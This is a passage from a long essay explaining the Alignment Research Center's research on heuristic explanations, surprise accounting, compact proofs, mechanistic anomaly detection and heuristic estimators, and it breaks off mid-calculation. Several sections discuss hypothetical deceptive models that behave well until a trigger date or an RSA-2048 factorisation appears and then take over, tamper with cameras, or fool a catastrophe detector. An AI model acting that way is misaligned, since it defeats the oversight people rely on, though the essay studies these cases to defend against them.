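Suppose a circuit with 10 input bits outputs 1 on all 1,024 possible inputs. If we presume that each output is a fair and independent coin flip, the probability that all of them are 1 is 2⁻¹⁰²⁴, so the score with no explanation is −1,024. (The paper prints 2⁻ⁿ for a circuit with n inputs, apparently a slip for 2 to the power −2ⁿ.)

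Checking every input proves the statement and raises its probability to 1, so the first term becomes 0. But the proof has 1,024 steps, so even at one bit per step the score is −1,024. Christiano and colleagues consider such a proof a valid but bad explanation. The proof replaces the mystery of why the circuit always outputs 1 with that of why all 1,024 checks happened to succeed.

Suppose 100 bits are enough to describe a structure that guarantees an output of 1. The score is −100, a gain of 924 bits. An incomplete explanation can also help. If 20 bits are enough to show that the output is an OR of two apparently unrelated bits, each output is 1 with probability 3/4. The remaining surprise is 1,024 × log₂(4/3), or about 425 bits, so the score is about −445.

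The paper describes the exact formula as unreasonable because length is only a rough substitute for surprise. The formula penalizes every step of an argument as if it were a coincidence, though some steps are routine. For example, an explanation that works through the same calculation for 50 similar gates is long, but after the first few gates nobody would be surprised that it works for the rest.

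### From 256 bits to 23

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later replaced length with surprise accounting, the measure it used on the 10-parameter network. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* introduces this measure with a circuit that has eight inputs and always outputs TRUE. The top and bottom halves of the circuit each use all eight inputs, and an OR gate combines their results.

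| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates in the two halves | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also that each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Specifying that the final gate is an OR takes one bit, because it could equally have been an AND. This proves nothing about the circuit, but it removes more than half the surprise. Describing the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits and saves about 15, so it gains almost nothing by itself. Its value becomes clear only with the last observation, which completes a proof that the bottom half of the circuit computes the opposite of the top half, so one of the two is always TRUE.

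The designer of the circuit chose the top half at random and worked out the bottom half from it, so there was no reason to expect a better explanation. For a network that has memorized a list of facts, the best explanation may be a lookup table. The table is good enough if no other explanation has a lower total.

Rissanen uses bits differently. Given the circuit's 256 outputs as data, his minimum description length principle would select a much simpler circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. ARC needs to explain why the original circuit produces those outputs, so it can't replace that circuit with a simpler one.

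### Shorter proofs of accuracy

Some evidence from trained networks suggests that shorter explanations provide more understanding. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right on about 99.9% of inputs. The researchers worked out how one network found the largest number, confirmed that the others worked the same way, and used this understanding to prove lower bounds on the networks' accuracy.

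The network gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. A proof that uses none of these facts requires running the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million. Using some of them makes it possible to treat the parts that choose a number separately from the parts that copy it, and to check only sequences with at most three different numbers.

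| Proof | Approximate arithmetic operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Treat the network's parts separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the interpretation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof is about 4 million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. Across 102 proof strategies, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed both to require and to provide more understanding. They measured understanding by counting the dimensions of the network's behaviour that a proof leaves unexplained, about 2³⁰ for the first proof and 2¹⁴ for the second. Nobody had to judge whether a proof was enlightening, which supports ARC's hope of measuring explanations without human readers. But the proofs relied on structure that people had already found in these networks, so the experiment doesn't test explanations that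 nobody could understand.

In principle, an explanation does not have to make sense to people. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a framework for judging interpretability research, treats compact proofs as a way to test the accuracy and simplicity of explanations from any source. A verifier program reads the weights and the explanation and returns a guaranteed bound, so only the program has to be able to use the explanation.

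Gross and colleagues call the difficulty compounding structureless errors. Networks contain small irregularities that nobody can explain, and anyone proving a bound has to assume that these combine in the worst possible way. For example, 100 errors of size 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but if the signs are unknown, the proven bound can be no lower than 1. The bound can become useless even when the actual errors are tiny.

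The Alignment Research Center (ARC) supported this work but concluded that proofs would not be practical for large networks, because proving that structure is absent is so hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, although it would be astonishing if they weren't. An ARC explanation would presume that the errors are unrelated until someone points out a relation. Gabriel Wu drafted such an explanation for the same transformer, roughly following the second proof but approximating the errors instead of bounding them. According to ARC, his estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

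### Length depends on the language and the reader

A number of bits means little until we fix the language. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) restates the standard result that the length of the shortest program for an object differs between any two programming languages by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the object. A constant of a few thousand bits hardly matters for a network with a trillion parameters, but for the 10-input circuit it could exceed the entire gain of 924 bits and so reverse the ranking of two explanations.

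Surprise accounting depends on a similar choice. The final OR gate adds one bit of surprise if AND and OR were equally likely beforehand. If designers of such circuits used OR nine times out of ten, it would add only 0.15 bits. This dependence is less serious than the logicians' disagreement over George the chaplain, because researchers can agree on a language and starting probabilities before they see the explanations. They would then all get the same count, although their choice would still be a matter of judgement.

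The reader's computing time matters too. Someone with unlimited time doesn't need an explanation of a circuit, because they can run it on every input. Finzi and colleagues studied a related problem for data. They consider only programs that run within a time limit T, and look for the program P that minimizes

ℓ(P) + E[−log₂ P(D)],

where ℓ(P) is the program's length and the second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data D using the probabilities that P assigns. They call the length of the best program the data's epiplexity, and count the remaining bits as randomness for a reader with that much time.

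If a pseudorandom generator produces a million bits from an unknown 256-bit seed, a reader with unlimited time could try every seed, so only about 256 bits would remain uncertain. To a reader with realistic limits, all million bits look like noise. That reader can learn almost nothing from them, so the epiplexity is close to zero. The time limit has the opposite effect in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follows a few simple rules. A reader with enough time can simulate the rules exactly, but a reader with less time does better by learning about gliders and other recurring shapes. The best program for the second reader can therefore be longer than the rules that generated the data.

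Epiplexity makes precise an idea that ARC also needs, that a description is useful only if its reader can use it in the time available. It measures what a model can learn from data, not how well an explanation accounts for a trained network, so it doesn't replace the missing formula. It is also hard to use in training. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that the usual ways of estimating epiplexity don't provide a signal that gradient descent can follow without heavy computation, and proposes an approximation that does.

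Neither measure accounts for what people want to know. Finzi and colleagues say that epiplexity does not depend on whether the structure is relevant to any particular task. ARC's measure can leave out what matters most if it is rare. Suppose a model gives one strange output in a million training runs. Treating this as a one-in-a-million accident takes about 21 bits. If the mechanism behind it takes 200 bits to describe, the explanation with the fewest total bits leaves the mechanism out, even if it is the only part of the network that anyone should worry about.

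This is one reason ARC plans to build the explanation during training. The 200 bits might then be worth using, since training had to put the mechanism there. No experiment has yet shown that this works for a large network.

### Looking for unusual reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection is ARC's proposed bridge from unreadable explanations to latent knowledge. Mark Xu, one of the three authors of the 2022 paper, described it in an interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP. Xu began with a factory that doesn't know what a bad product looks like but does know that its average product is good. The factory can measure each product and reject the unusual ones. ARC would apply the same test to a model's reasons instead of its outputs:

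1. Collect many situations in which people are confident that the model behaved well.
2. Find an explanation of why it behaved as it did in those situations.
3. For each new output, check whether the same explanation accounts for it.
4. If it doesn't, take the model offline and investigate or retrain it.

In the earlier camera example, the model predicts a picture on the trusted data because someone will be in the room. If it later predicts the same picture because someone will tamper with the camera, the explanation from the trusted data no longer fits, and the detector flags the prediction. People supply the trusted data, but nobody has to find the part of the network that represents a person or a camera.

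Filan asked about a model that plans to behave well until day 50 and then take over. If training covers only the first 40 days, the model's behaviour looks perfect. But the model checks the date every day, and Xu argued that any explanation of its good behaviour has to include the fact that this check always gives the same result during training. On day 50 the result changes, and the detector can flag the change without anyone knowing what the model is about to do.

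The same rule causes false alarms. A harmless model may also check the date, and if all its training data came from before 2024, the first day of 2024 would look like an anomaly. Xu therefore considers two cases separately. If new situations come from the same distribution as the trusted ones, the detector can flag everything it hasn't seen before. After a million trusted examples, the false alarm rate should be roughly one in a million, and more data would lower it further. This argument doesn't apply if the distribution changes.

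Xu hopes that when circumstances change, a well-behaved model will handle new events with familiar reasoning. A model that learned to add uses the same procedure on numbers larger than any in its training data. An AI journalist can report a coup as it reports other news, by describing what its cameras show. If it invented the story instead, the detector should flag this.

Description length helps with the simpler examples. "It adds the two numbers" is a shorter explanation than "it adds the two numbers, which are below 1,000", and it also covers larger numbers. The model that waits for day 50 has no equally short explanation, because its good behaviour depends on the date. But the behaviour of a harmless model that handles leap years differently also depends on the date, so length alone doesn't distinguish the two.

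Filan pressed the point with the example of an AI that commands part of an army and faces a mutiny for the first time. It needs new plans, so its reasoning matches its earlier reasoning only when described very generally. Described that generally, a model that always waits for a chance to take over is also doing the same thing every day, including the day it gets the chance. Xu called the objection extremely valid. Someone has to decide how general an explanation can be before "the same reason" becomes meaningless, and this looks like the kind of judgement that ARC hoped to avoid.

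### Does the narrower problem still serve safety?

Someone could accept the mathematics of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) estimators and still doubt that they would make an AI system safe. ARC describes a simple scheme in which one process searches for kinds of input that set off a catastrophe detector, while another trains the model to set it off less. The scheme relies on sampling, which is slow, and a model smarter than the detector could fool the detector.

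Better estimators would speed up the scheme, but they wouldn't stop a model from fooling the detector. If a model can fool it, even an exact estimate gives the probability of the wrong event. Fixing this would take something like anomaly detection, the part of the programme closest to what people care about. ARC has mostly put that part on hold, which made its research question more precise.

Even with a perfect detector, estimating the probability of catastrophe may not be enough to show that a model is safe. In his critique of ARC's plan, David Matolcsi considers a model that misbehaves only when its input contains an astronomically rare trigger, such as the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. On ordinary inputs the probability of catastrophe is practically zero, and an estimator that returns zero is right. The model is still dangerous if it uses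 the trigger as evidence that testing is over.

Another doubt concerns the input distribution. ARC's overview of its research argues that the estimator may learn about real-world inputs by sampling them, because training may have shaped the model to deceive us but nothing has shaped the world that way. That is less true of text written by other models, which a deployed model now reads a lot of in web pages, users' messages and the output of other agents. Sampling still measures these inputs correctly, but they are a less reliable record of what people want, and ARC needs such a record to define good behaviour.

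Estimators might also speed up ordinary training, which would help developers build more capable models as well as safer ones. This is a minor concern for now, because ordinary training was slightly more efficient in ARC's own comparison on random networks.

Christiano gives ARC's best answer in *Returning to ARC*. He wants to explain why a model does well in training, use the explanation to predict what it will do in new circumstances, and use those predictions to define a better training objective. If a model gives true answers only when it classifies its situation as training, a full explanation of its accuracy would have to include that classification. We could then predict that its accuracy will fall once the classification changes, without first seeing it give false answers. This would also work for the RSA-2048 model if the explanation included the trigger.

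The answer is persuasive about why explanations would be valuable, and Christiano doesn't claim that the link to safety is obvious. It depends on two assumptions. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. Including smaller benefits, he expects the next few years of work to cut the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

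Christiano defends the gamble as a backup because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. If ARC's technical bet fails, he thinks there is a good chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. That work would test whether ARC can find explanations, but not whether it can use them to create a better training objective. Christiano says ARC has not spent much time on that second step recently.

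## Can explanations be learned instead of written by hand?

An explanation of a large trained network would be far too long for anyone to write, so ARC hopes that a search process will find one. The logicians, by contrast, relied on people to enter every fact and default rule, as Cyc's staff did for decades.

The Alignment Research Center described this hope in its early post on explaining model behaviours. If researchers had a formal definition of an explanation and a program to score candidates, finding an explanation would be a search problem. The center suggests that an explanation of why GPT-3 associates "happy" with "smile" might need no more parameters than the model's own 175 billion.

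Larger explanations take longer to find by search. Suppose we train a model by trying random changes until one lowers the loss, and each change takes 20 bits to specify. Finding a particular change takes about 2²⁰ tries, or about a million. If we can also update the explanation with a change of at most 20 bits, finding that change takes at most about a million tries, so we can keep updating the explanation as the model trains. ARC thought the argument probably extended to gradient descent, the usual training method, which calculates how to adjust the weights instead of guessing.

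An explanation can be longer than the model it explains. The rules of the Game of Life take perhaps 200 bits to state, but a correlation between its cells might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC argued that such a pattern matters only if it often arises by chance when the model runs, so a search that examines as many random cells as the model simulates should find it. ARC had neither a proof that this works in general nor a clear counterexample.

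### An algorithm that follows training

The Alignment Research Center stated this hope as a conjecture in 2025, in a "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle. A training algorithm, Train, takes a random seed s that determines the initial weights and the choice of training data, and outputs the trained weights θ = Train(s). An explaining algorithm, Explain, takes the same seed and outputs an explanation π = Explain(s).

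For every architecture M there is an estimator G such that, for every algorithm Train, there is an algorithm Explain that takes at most a constant multiple of Train's time, such that, for every tolerance ε > 0,

E_{c,s}[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_{c,s}[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

As in the main version, G must be mechanistic and keep to the time limit set by sampling.

Researchers may design Explain for a particular training method, but G has to work for every training method. Because Explain has the seed, it can replay every step of training. The error is now an average over seeds as well as contexts, so the explanation may be poor for a few training runs. The main version of the principle is the special case where both algorithms have unlimited computing time, so Train can choose the worst possible weights and Explain can choose the most helpful explanation.

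If explaining a network takes as long as training it, the total time doubles. ARC considers this a small sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe. But the conjecture allows any constant multiple, so it could be true even if explaining a network took 50 times as long as training it, which few developers would accept.

The random context c is still needed, because otherwise Explain could sample the finished network and store the average.

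### A network with one trained layer

The networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* have random weights, so the estimator needs no explanation. ARC's first serious attempt at a trained network has n₀ inputs, one very wide hidden layer of n₁ neurons, and a single output. The first-layer weights are random and stay fixed. Training changes only the second-layer weights v₁, v₂, and so on, which combine the hidden neurons into the sum

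f(x) = v₁φ(w₁·x) + v₂φ(w₂·x) + ⋯,

where wᵢ contains the first-layer weights of neuron i and φ is the activation function. Another activation function turns f(x) into the output. The aim is to estimate the average output on standard normal inputs. The estimator must match sampling for every choice of second-layer weights, on average over the random first layer.

Cumulant propagation works for wide random networks because low-order cumulants matter most there, but training can change this. Suppose the input x is a single number and training has made f(x) almost exactly x³ − 3x, which is possible with a suitable φ. Then f(x) has mean 0 and variance 6. An estimator that tracks only the mean and variance treats f(x) as normal and estimates the average of ReLU(f(x)) as √6/√(2π), or about 0.977. The true average is 0.755, and averaging over about 50 random inputs would typically give an equally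 good estimate.

Tracking more cumulants doesn't fix this. The third cumulant of f(x) is 0, so including it doesn't change the estimate. The fourth is 3,240, and the standard correction for it changes the estimate to −2.69, which is impossible because ReLU never outputs a negative number.

ARC solves this by describing f itself in the explanation, using Hermite polynomials. With one input, the first four are 1, x, x² − 1 and x³ − 3x, so the function in this example needs only one coefficient. With n₀ inputs, the coefficients of degree d form a tensor, a table with d indices and n₀ᵈ entries. Ten inputs give 10 entries at degree 1, 100 at degree 2 and 100,000 at degree 5. If the hidden layer has a million neurons, an explanation no longer than the list of second-layer weights has room for every tensor up to degree 5. According to ARC, all the tensors the estimator needs will fit whenever n₁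 is larger than the number of samples it has to match.

ARC also believes that an explaining algorithm can learn the tensors during training. This is plausible because each coefficient is a weighted sum of v₁, v₂ and so on. When a training step changes these weights, the algorithm can calculate the change in each coefficient without recomputing the coefficient from scratch.

The estimator then has to compute the average output from the tensors. It does this using the cumulants of f(x), each of which is an infinite sum of products of tensor entries. The simplest is the variance, which for one input and coefficients a₁, a₂, a₃, … equals a₁² + 2a₂² + 6a₃² + ⋯. For x³ − 3x, this gives 6. Higher cumulants involve many more combinations of entries. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator can approximate the sums by brute force in the time allowed. For layers that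 are large but not enormous, ARC was still looking in 2025 for a quick way to recognise combinations too small to matter.

Even a complete solution might be slower than sampling in practice, because the algorithm is likely to be complicated. It would also cover only one trained layer. As of May 2026, the estimation results on the Alignment Research Center's website were for random networks and random products, not trained networks.

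### Structure that is easy to hide

One idea for deeper networks is to use a compressed version of the weights as the explanation. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights and the second 500 repeat the first 500. An estimator that treats all 1,000 as independent will miss the correlations caused by the repetition. The explanation could be a short program that stores 500 weights and copies them. If ARC had an estimator that worked on everything that can't be compressed this way, it could apply that estimator to the short program.

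But some structure is easy to create and very hard to find afterwards. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them from the product with an ordinary computer. An obfuscator rewrites a program to hide how it works without changing its outputs. If a network's weights contained an obfuscated program, a good explanation could exist without anyone being able to find it from the weights.

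*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Alignment Research Center, 2024) studies a formal version of a related problem. An attacker changes a function's output on one secret input, and a defender tries to detect that input when it arrives. If a strong form of obfuscation exists, no efficient defence works for all circuits of reasonable size.

Unlike this defender, an explaining algorithm has the random seed as well as the finished network. If training starts with a readable program and then obfuscates it, Explain can replay the first steps and save the readable version. This is a good answer whenever the structure is visible at some stage of training.

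Gradient descent changes the weights a little at a time, and there may be no step at which anyone could read off what the network is learning. The Alignment Research Center concedes in a 2025 post that it is unclear whether an explaining process would have time to find the right compression whenever training has had time to find the structure. A later post gives another reason why compressing the weights may not be enough. A network might start by applying a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse, to its own weights. The explanation might then need to compress the function's output instead.

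It can also be hard to tell which of two mechanisms produced a result. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with Fermat's test for primes. To test n, we pick a random number a below n and check whether aⁿ leaves remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes whichever a we pick, but so do rare composite numbers called Carmichael numbers, such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17.

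An intermediate step of the calculation distinguishes 561 from a prime. Dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves remainder 67, and dividing 67² by 561 leaves remainder 1. If 561 were prime, only numbers with remainder 1 or −1 could have a square with remainder 1. Mathematicians found this improved test by studying primes, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC) needs an algorithm that can find such differences in behaviour nobody has studied. ARC's early post warns that if no efficient method can distinguish good actions from sensor tampering, even perfectly labelled examples won't be enough to train a detector.

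Replaying the training also requires a record of it from the start. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi considers a company that only fine-tunes a base model it trained earlier. ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

### Explanations that nobody can check

A proof checker can verify a proof from any source, but ARC doesn't require explanations to be verifiable. The earlier case of a training process that searches for an extreme network shows why.

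Suppose a network has 1,000 parameter bits, and each setting of them gives an unrelated random function from 20 input bits to one output bit. The fraction of inputs on which such a function outputs 1 has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.0005. The highest of K random draws is about √(2 ln K) standard deviations above the mean, which is about 37 for K = 2¹⁰⁰⁰. If training selects the function with the highest average output, that average will therefore be about 0.518.

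The function's average output is 0.518, and no structure in the function accounts for the 0.018 above 0.5. If an estimator checks 10,000 of the 1,048,576 possible inputs and assumes that the outputs for the rest are half 1s and half 0s, it is wrong by about 0.018. Averaging the outputs for 10,000 random inputs has a typical error of only 0.005. The explaining algorithm can record that training picked the function for its high average. The estimator can then calculate 0.518, but only by assuming the record is correct.

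The Alignment Research Center (ARC) considered requiring verifiable explanations and multiplying the estimator's time by the number of parameters. In this example, the estimator would then have time for 10 million runs, enough to check every input without the record. For a network with a trillion parameters, that much extra computation would be impossible. ARC prefers to rely on a guarantee that the explaining algorithm gives accurate estimates on average over training runs, so that nobody has to check each explanation.

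This is reasonable for a developer who runs both algorithms, but an outside auditor would have to trust the developer's explanation or repeat the training.

### Matolcsi's objections

Matolcsi is more worried about models that learn from real data. The Alignment Research Center's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends his posts to readers who want to understand the objections. In a more recent overview, the center says that much of what is now central to its plan came after those posts.

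The biggest worry in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* is about what Matolcsi calls empirical regularities. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did. The reasons the text had this pattern lie outside the network, in American politics, so an explanation of the network has to take the pattern as given. But if an explanation can take any pattern as given, it can also take as given that the model behaves well when asked to, even though the model might be behaving well in order to deceive.

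In 2026 an ARC researcher replied in the comments that ARC now wants to explain everything in a purely computational system. For example, an estimator should be able to deduce how much a chess program's chance of winning falls when it loses its queen. ARC would take facts as given only when they concern data from an unknown source, and would prefer simple facts. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but the statement that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model. The principle is sensible, but ARC has not tested it. Another commenter from ARC had already conceded that no realistic use of explanations for alignment could avoid the problem.

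Matolcsi also doubts that the search would focus on the right explanations. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. If deeper explanations score better, the search may waste computing time rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach anything related to deception. ARC could reward only explanations that the model itself "knows", but Matolcsi isn't sure this makes sense.

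One commenter replied that models in ordinary training can also either memorize facts or derive them, and that lowering the loss is enough to determine which they do. Matolcsi answered that ordinary training only has to find what improves performance, while ARC's search would also have to find an explanation of scheming, even if that explanation didn't improve performance.

The 2026 reply replaces the idea of choosing what to explain with a single explanation of all the network's structure. For a network with a trillion parameters, this explanation would be roughly as large as the network. The estimator would handle unstructured details in the computing time available. A very specific question that takes n bits to state might need another n bits of advice. This change makes the goal clearer but, as the reply acknowledges, also makes the agenda look more ambitious.

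Models' use of tools creates a further difficulty. If a model runs Python code, searches the web or talks to people, an explanation of its success has to include facts about them, and nobody can deduce the contents of the internet from a network's weights. ARC proposes to learn these facts by training a predictor of the environment alongside the explanation, but acknowledges that this brings back the question of which facts to learn.

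Some explanations also depend on goals. We expect food on a shop's shelves because the staff are competent and stocking shelves is their job, even if we know nothing about the suppliers. Matolcsi imagines an AI that guards a diamond. "The AI is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond" explains the picture equally well whether the AI protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras. He never learned how ARC would decide when such an explanation is acceptable. According to the reply, the danger is indeed real if the AI builds another AI to do the job, and the reply contains no promise that ARC's methods would keep the new one aligned.

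The search also has to begin during pre-training, when the model is only learning to predict the next word. The explanation of the model's good predictions must be general enough to adapt later to specific questions, such as why the cameras show a diamond. Matolcsi accepts that this is possible in theory, because the model's own abilities adapt this way too, but finds it daunting.

He gives the full plan roughly a 0% chance of working and reports that people at ARC usually gave it 10–20%. As he acknowledges, his arguments mostly show that ARC lacks a method, not that no method could exist. He would be very impressed by a single method that explained several small networks trained on different algorithmic tasks. ARC's AlgZoo analyses don't pass this test, because researchers worked out each one by hand.

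### What language models learned

Language models are the best evidence that learning can replace handwritten knowledge. In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed testing computers on sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." The computer has to work out what "it" refers to, and the answer changes if "big" becomes "small". By 2019, a language model trained on many similar puzzles could answer about 90% of a standard set correctly, although nobody had written rules about trophies or suitcases for it. Today's models can also conclude that a letter will arrive by Thursday and withdraw the conclusion when they learn of a postal strike.

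But this success did not answer the logicians' question, because learning provided the ability to make everyday inferences without providing a formal theory of them. If a language model concludes that George the chaplain drinks beer, we still don't know whether that conclusion is reasonable, and we can't read from the weights which default rules, if any, produced it. We also can't deduce the model's accuracy from how it works.

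ARC needs the theory because it wants estimates that people can rely on even when they can't check them. A second network trained to predict a model's average output from the model's weights might be accurate for models like those in its training data. But we would have little reason to trust its estimate of a rare disaster, since it would have learned from examples and nobody would know how it reached its answers. A learned explanation therefore helps only if a fixed estimator, with rules that people understand, can use it.

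Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A mathematical philosophy of explanations in mechanistic interpretability* that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. Even if they are right, an estimator needs those explanations in a form it can use. ARC's clearest example is its explanation of the network with one trained layer. Every number in that explanation is a Hermite coefficient with an exact definition, so the estimator can put it directly into a formula. ARC has nothing comparable for a network with all its layers trained.

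With learned explanations, people would have to design an estimator instead of writing millions of rules. But the estimator does the job of the logicians' rules of inference, which also had problems. Even if a computer had learned the facts and defaults about Nixon from text, Reiter's logic would still have produced two extensions, one in which he is a pacifist and one in which he is not.

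## Do conflicting arguments bring back the old problem?

An estimator can face a choice like the one between the two extensions in the Nixon example. Two arguments about the same number may both be sound and still lead to different estimates. The estimator has to return one estimate, so it needs a rule for merging the arguments.

Merging is easy when the arguments concern separate parts of the quantity. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* gives the example of adding the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments, the best guess for each digit is 4.5, so the estimated total is 90. Calculating the digit for √101, which is 5, raises the estimate to 90.5, and calculating the digit for √102, which is 4, lowers it to 90 again. After all twenty calculations, the estimate equals the true total, 78. Each argument replaces a different guess,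 so none of them conflict. Merging becomes difficult when two arguments concern the same terms.

### Two estimates for one graph

Christiano and colleagues chose a problem about directed graphs, which consist of points (vertices) joined by weighted arrows (edges). A Hamiltonian cycle follows the arrows through every vertex exactly once and returns to its start, and its weight is the product of its edges' weights. The problem is to estimate the total weight of all such cycles. For large graphs, even approximating this total is extremely hard.

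A graph with three vertices is small enough to solve by hand. Let the edges 1→2 and 1→3 have weight 4, and let the other four edges (2→1, 2→3, 3→1 and 3→2) have weight 1. The graph has two Hamiltonian cycles, 1→2→3→1 and 1→3→2→1. Each has weight 4 × 1 × 1 = 4, so the true total is 8.

The naive estimate uses only the average edge weight, which is 12/6 = 2. It treats a cycle's three edges like any other three, so it gives each cycle a weight of 2³ = 8, for a total of 16 across the two cycles.

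Someone then points out that a cycle leaves each vertex exactly once. The average weight of the edges leaving vertex 1 is 4, and for vertices 2 and 3 it is 1 each, so this argument gives an estimate of 2 × 4 × 1 × 1 = 8. Someone else points out that a cycle also enters each vertex exactly once. The average weight of the edges entering vertex 1 is 1, and for vertices 2 and 3 it is 2.5 each, so this argument gives 2 × 1 × 2.5 × 2.5 = 12.5.

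Both arguments are sound, and neither makes the other irrelevant. We could average 8 and 12.5 to get 10.25, but this ignores the fact that both arguments lower the naive estimate for different reasons. The outgoing edges reduce it by a factor of 8/16 = 0.5, and the incoming edges by a factor of 12.5/16, or about 0.78. If we presume that these two corrections are independent, we should apply both:

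S_in × S_out / S₀ = 12.5 × 8 / 16 = 6.25,

where S₀ is the naive estimate and S_in and S_out are the estimates from the incoming and outgoing edges. (The formula as Christiano and colleagues print it has an extra factor of (n − 1)! for n vertices. This must be a slip, because when all the weights are equal the merged estimate has to equal S₀.)

The merged estimate is off by 1.75. That is better than the naive and incoming-edge estimates, but worse than the outgoing-edge estimate, which is exact. Always using the outgoing-edge estimate would fail on other graphs, though. If we reverse every arrow, the true total is still 8, but the incoming-edge estimate is now 8 and the outgoing-edge estimate is 12.5.

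When some weights are negative, the two estimates can have opposite signs. In that case, Christiano and colleagues merge the estimates for cycles of positive weight, separately merge those for cycles of negative weight, and subtract one result from the other. If the two results are nearly equal, the error can be very large relative to the answer.

### Picking the same edge twice

If we pick three edges at random, with replacement, choosing each edge with probability proportional to its weight, the chance that they form a cycle is proportional to the total we want. To form a cycle, they must include one edge leaving each vertex and one edge entering each vertex. The merged estimate treats these two conditions as independent, so it leaves out any dependence between them.

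They are related, because picking the same edge twice makes both conditions fail. The two conditions therefore hold together more often than independence would predict. Christiano and colleagues correct for this by presuming independence only among draws with no repeated edge:

P(in and out) ≈ P(in) × P(out) / P(no repeats).

In our graph, the chance of no repeats is 40.3%. With equal weights it would be 55.6%, and the merged estimate would already be right, so we only need to correct for the difference. The ratio of the two chances is 0.725, and 6.25/0.725 is about 8.62. The error has fallen from 1.75 to 0.62. (Christiano and colleagues write that we should multiply by the chance of no repeats, but their own derivation requires dividing by it.)

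In a large graph, the chance of no repeats is also hard to calculate exactly. Christiano and colleagues estimate it by presuming that edges repeat independently of one another. In our example this cruder method gives 7.77, which happens to be closer to 8 than the result of the exact calculation, because two errors partly offset each other.

They discovered the need for this correction by testing. On many kinds of random graph, the merged estimate was better than either of the estimates it combined. But when a few edges had very large weights, it was much worse than even the naive estimate. They traced the problem to the repeated edges and reported that the corrected estimate was typically much better than the outgoing-edge or incoming-edge estimate. Comparing the estimates with a measurable answer showed that the merging rule was bad, but people still had to work out why.

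### A variance below zero

Sometimes the merged estimate is not just inaccurate but impossible. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. One argument shows that the covariance of X and Y is 0.9, and another shows the same for Y and Z. Nobody has calculated the covariance of X and Z. The variance of X − 2Y + Z is

1 + 4 + 1 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2 cov(X, Z) = −1.2 + 2 cov(X, Z).

Cumulant propagation treats any covariance it isn't tracking as 0, so it estimates the variance as −1.2. But a variance can't be negative, because it is the average of a square. Both arguments are correct, and the mistake is presuming that X and Z are unrelated when both are closely related to Y.

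Christiano and colleagues reject replacing negative estimates with 0 because this discards the information in the two covariances and can violate linearity, since the estimates of the separate terms add up to −1.2, not 0. They also reject ignoring the covariances, because an estimator that drops every argument that could cause trouble might have to drop nearly all of them.

A better repair is to assume the maximum-entropy distribution, which is the most random distribution consistent with what we know. For these three variables, this means using the presumption of independence more carefully. We predict X as 0.9Y and Z as 0.9Y, and presume that the errors in the two predictions are unrelated. The covariance of X and Z is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the variance of X − 2Y + Z is −1.2 + 1.62 = 0.42. The two known covariances allow the third to be anything from 0.62 to 1, and 0.81 is the middle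 of that range.

The same idea works for a longer chain. Suppose five variables each have variance 1, and each has a covariance of 0.9 with the next. Setting the other covariances to 0 gives a variance of −2.2 for the alternating sum y₁ − y₂ + y₃ − y₄ + y₅. With maximum entropy, variables two steps apart have a covariance of 0.9², those three steps apart 0.9³, and so on, and the sum has a variance of about 1.06. For chains and other tree-like patterns, an algorithm can calculate this in time proportional to the number of variables. Christiano and colleagues don't know whether a similarly fast method exists for every pattern. An estimator could avoid the problem by tracking every covariance, but a million variables have about 500 billion covariances.

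### Higher moments

For relations among more than two variables, the repair becomes too slow or stops working. It can fail even for a single variable when we know some of its moments, which are the averages of its powers. Suppose X has mean 0, variance 1 and a fourth cumulant of 100, and its third and fifth cumulants are 0. Its fourth moment is then 3 + 100 = 103. If we presume that the unknown sixth cumulant is 0, its sixth moment is 15 + 1,500 = 1,515. The average of (100X − X³)² is therefore

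10,000 − 200 × 103 + 1,515 = −9,085,

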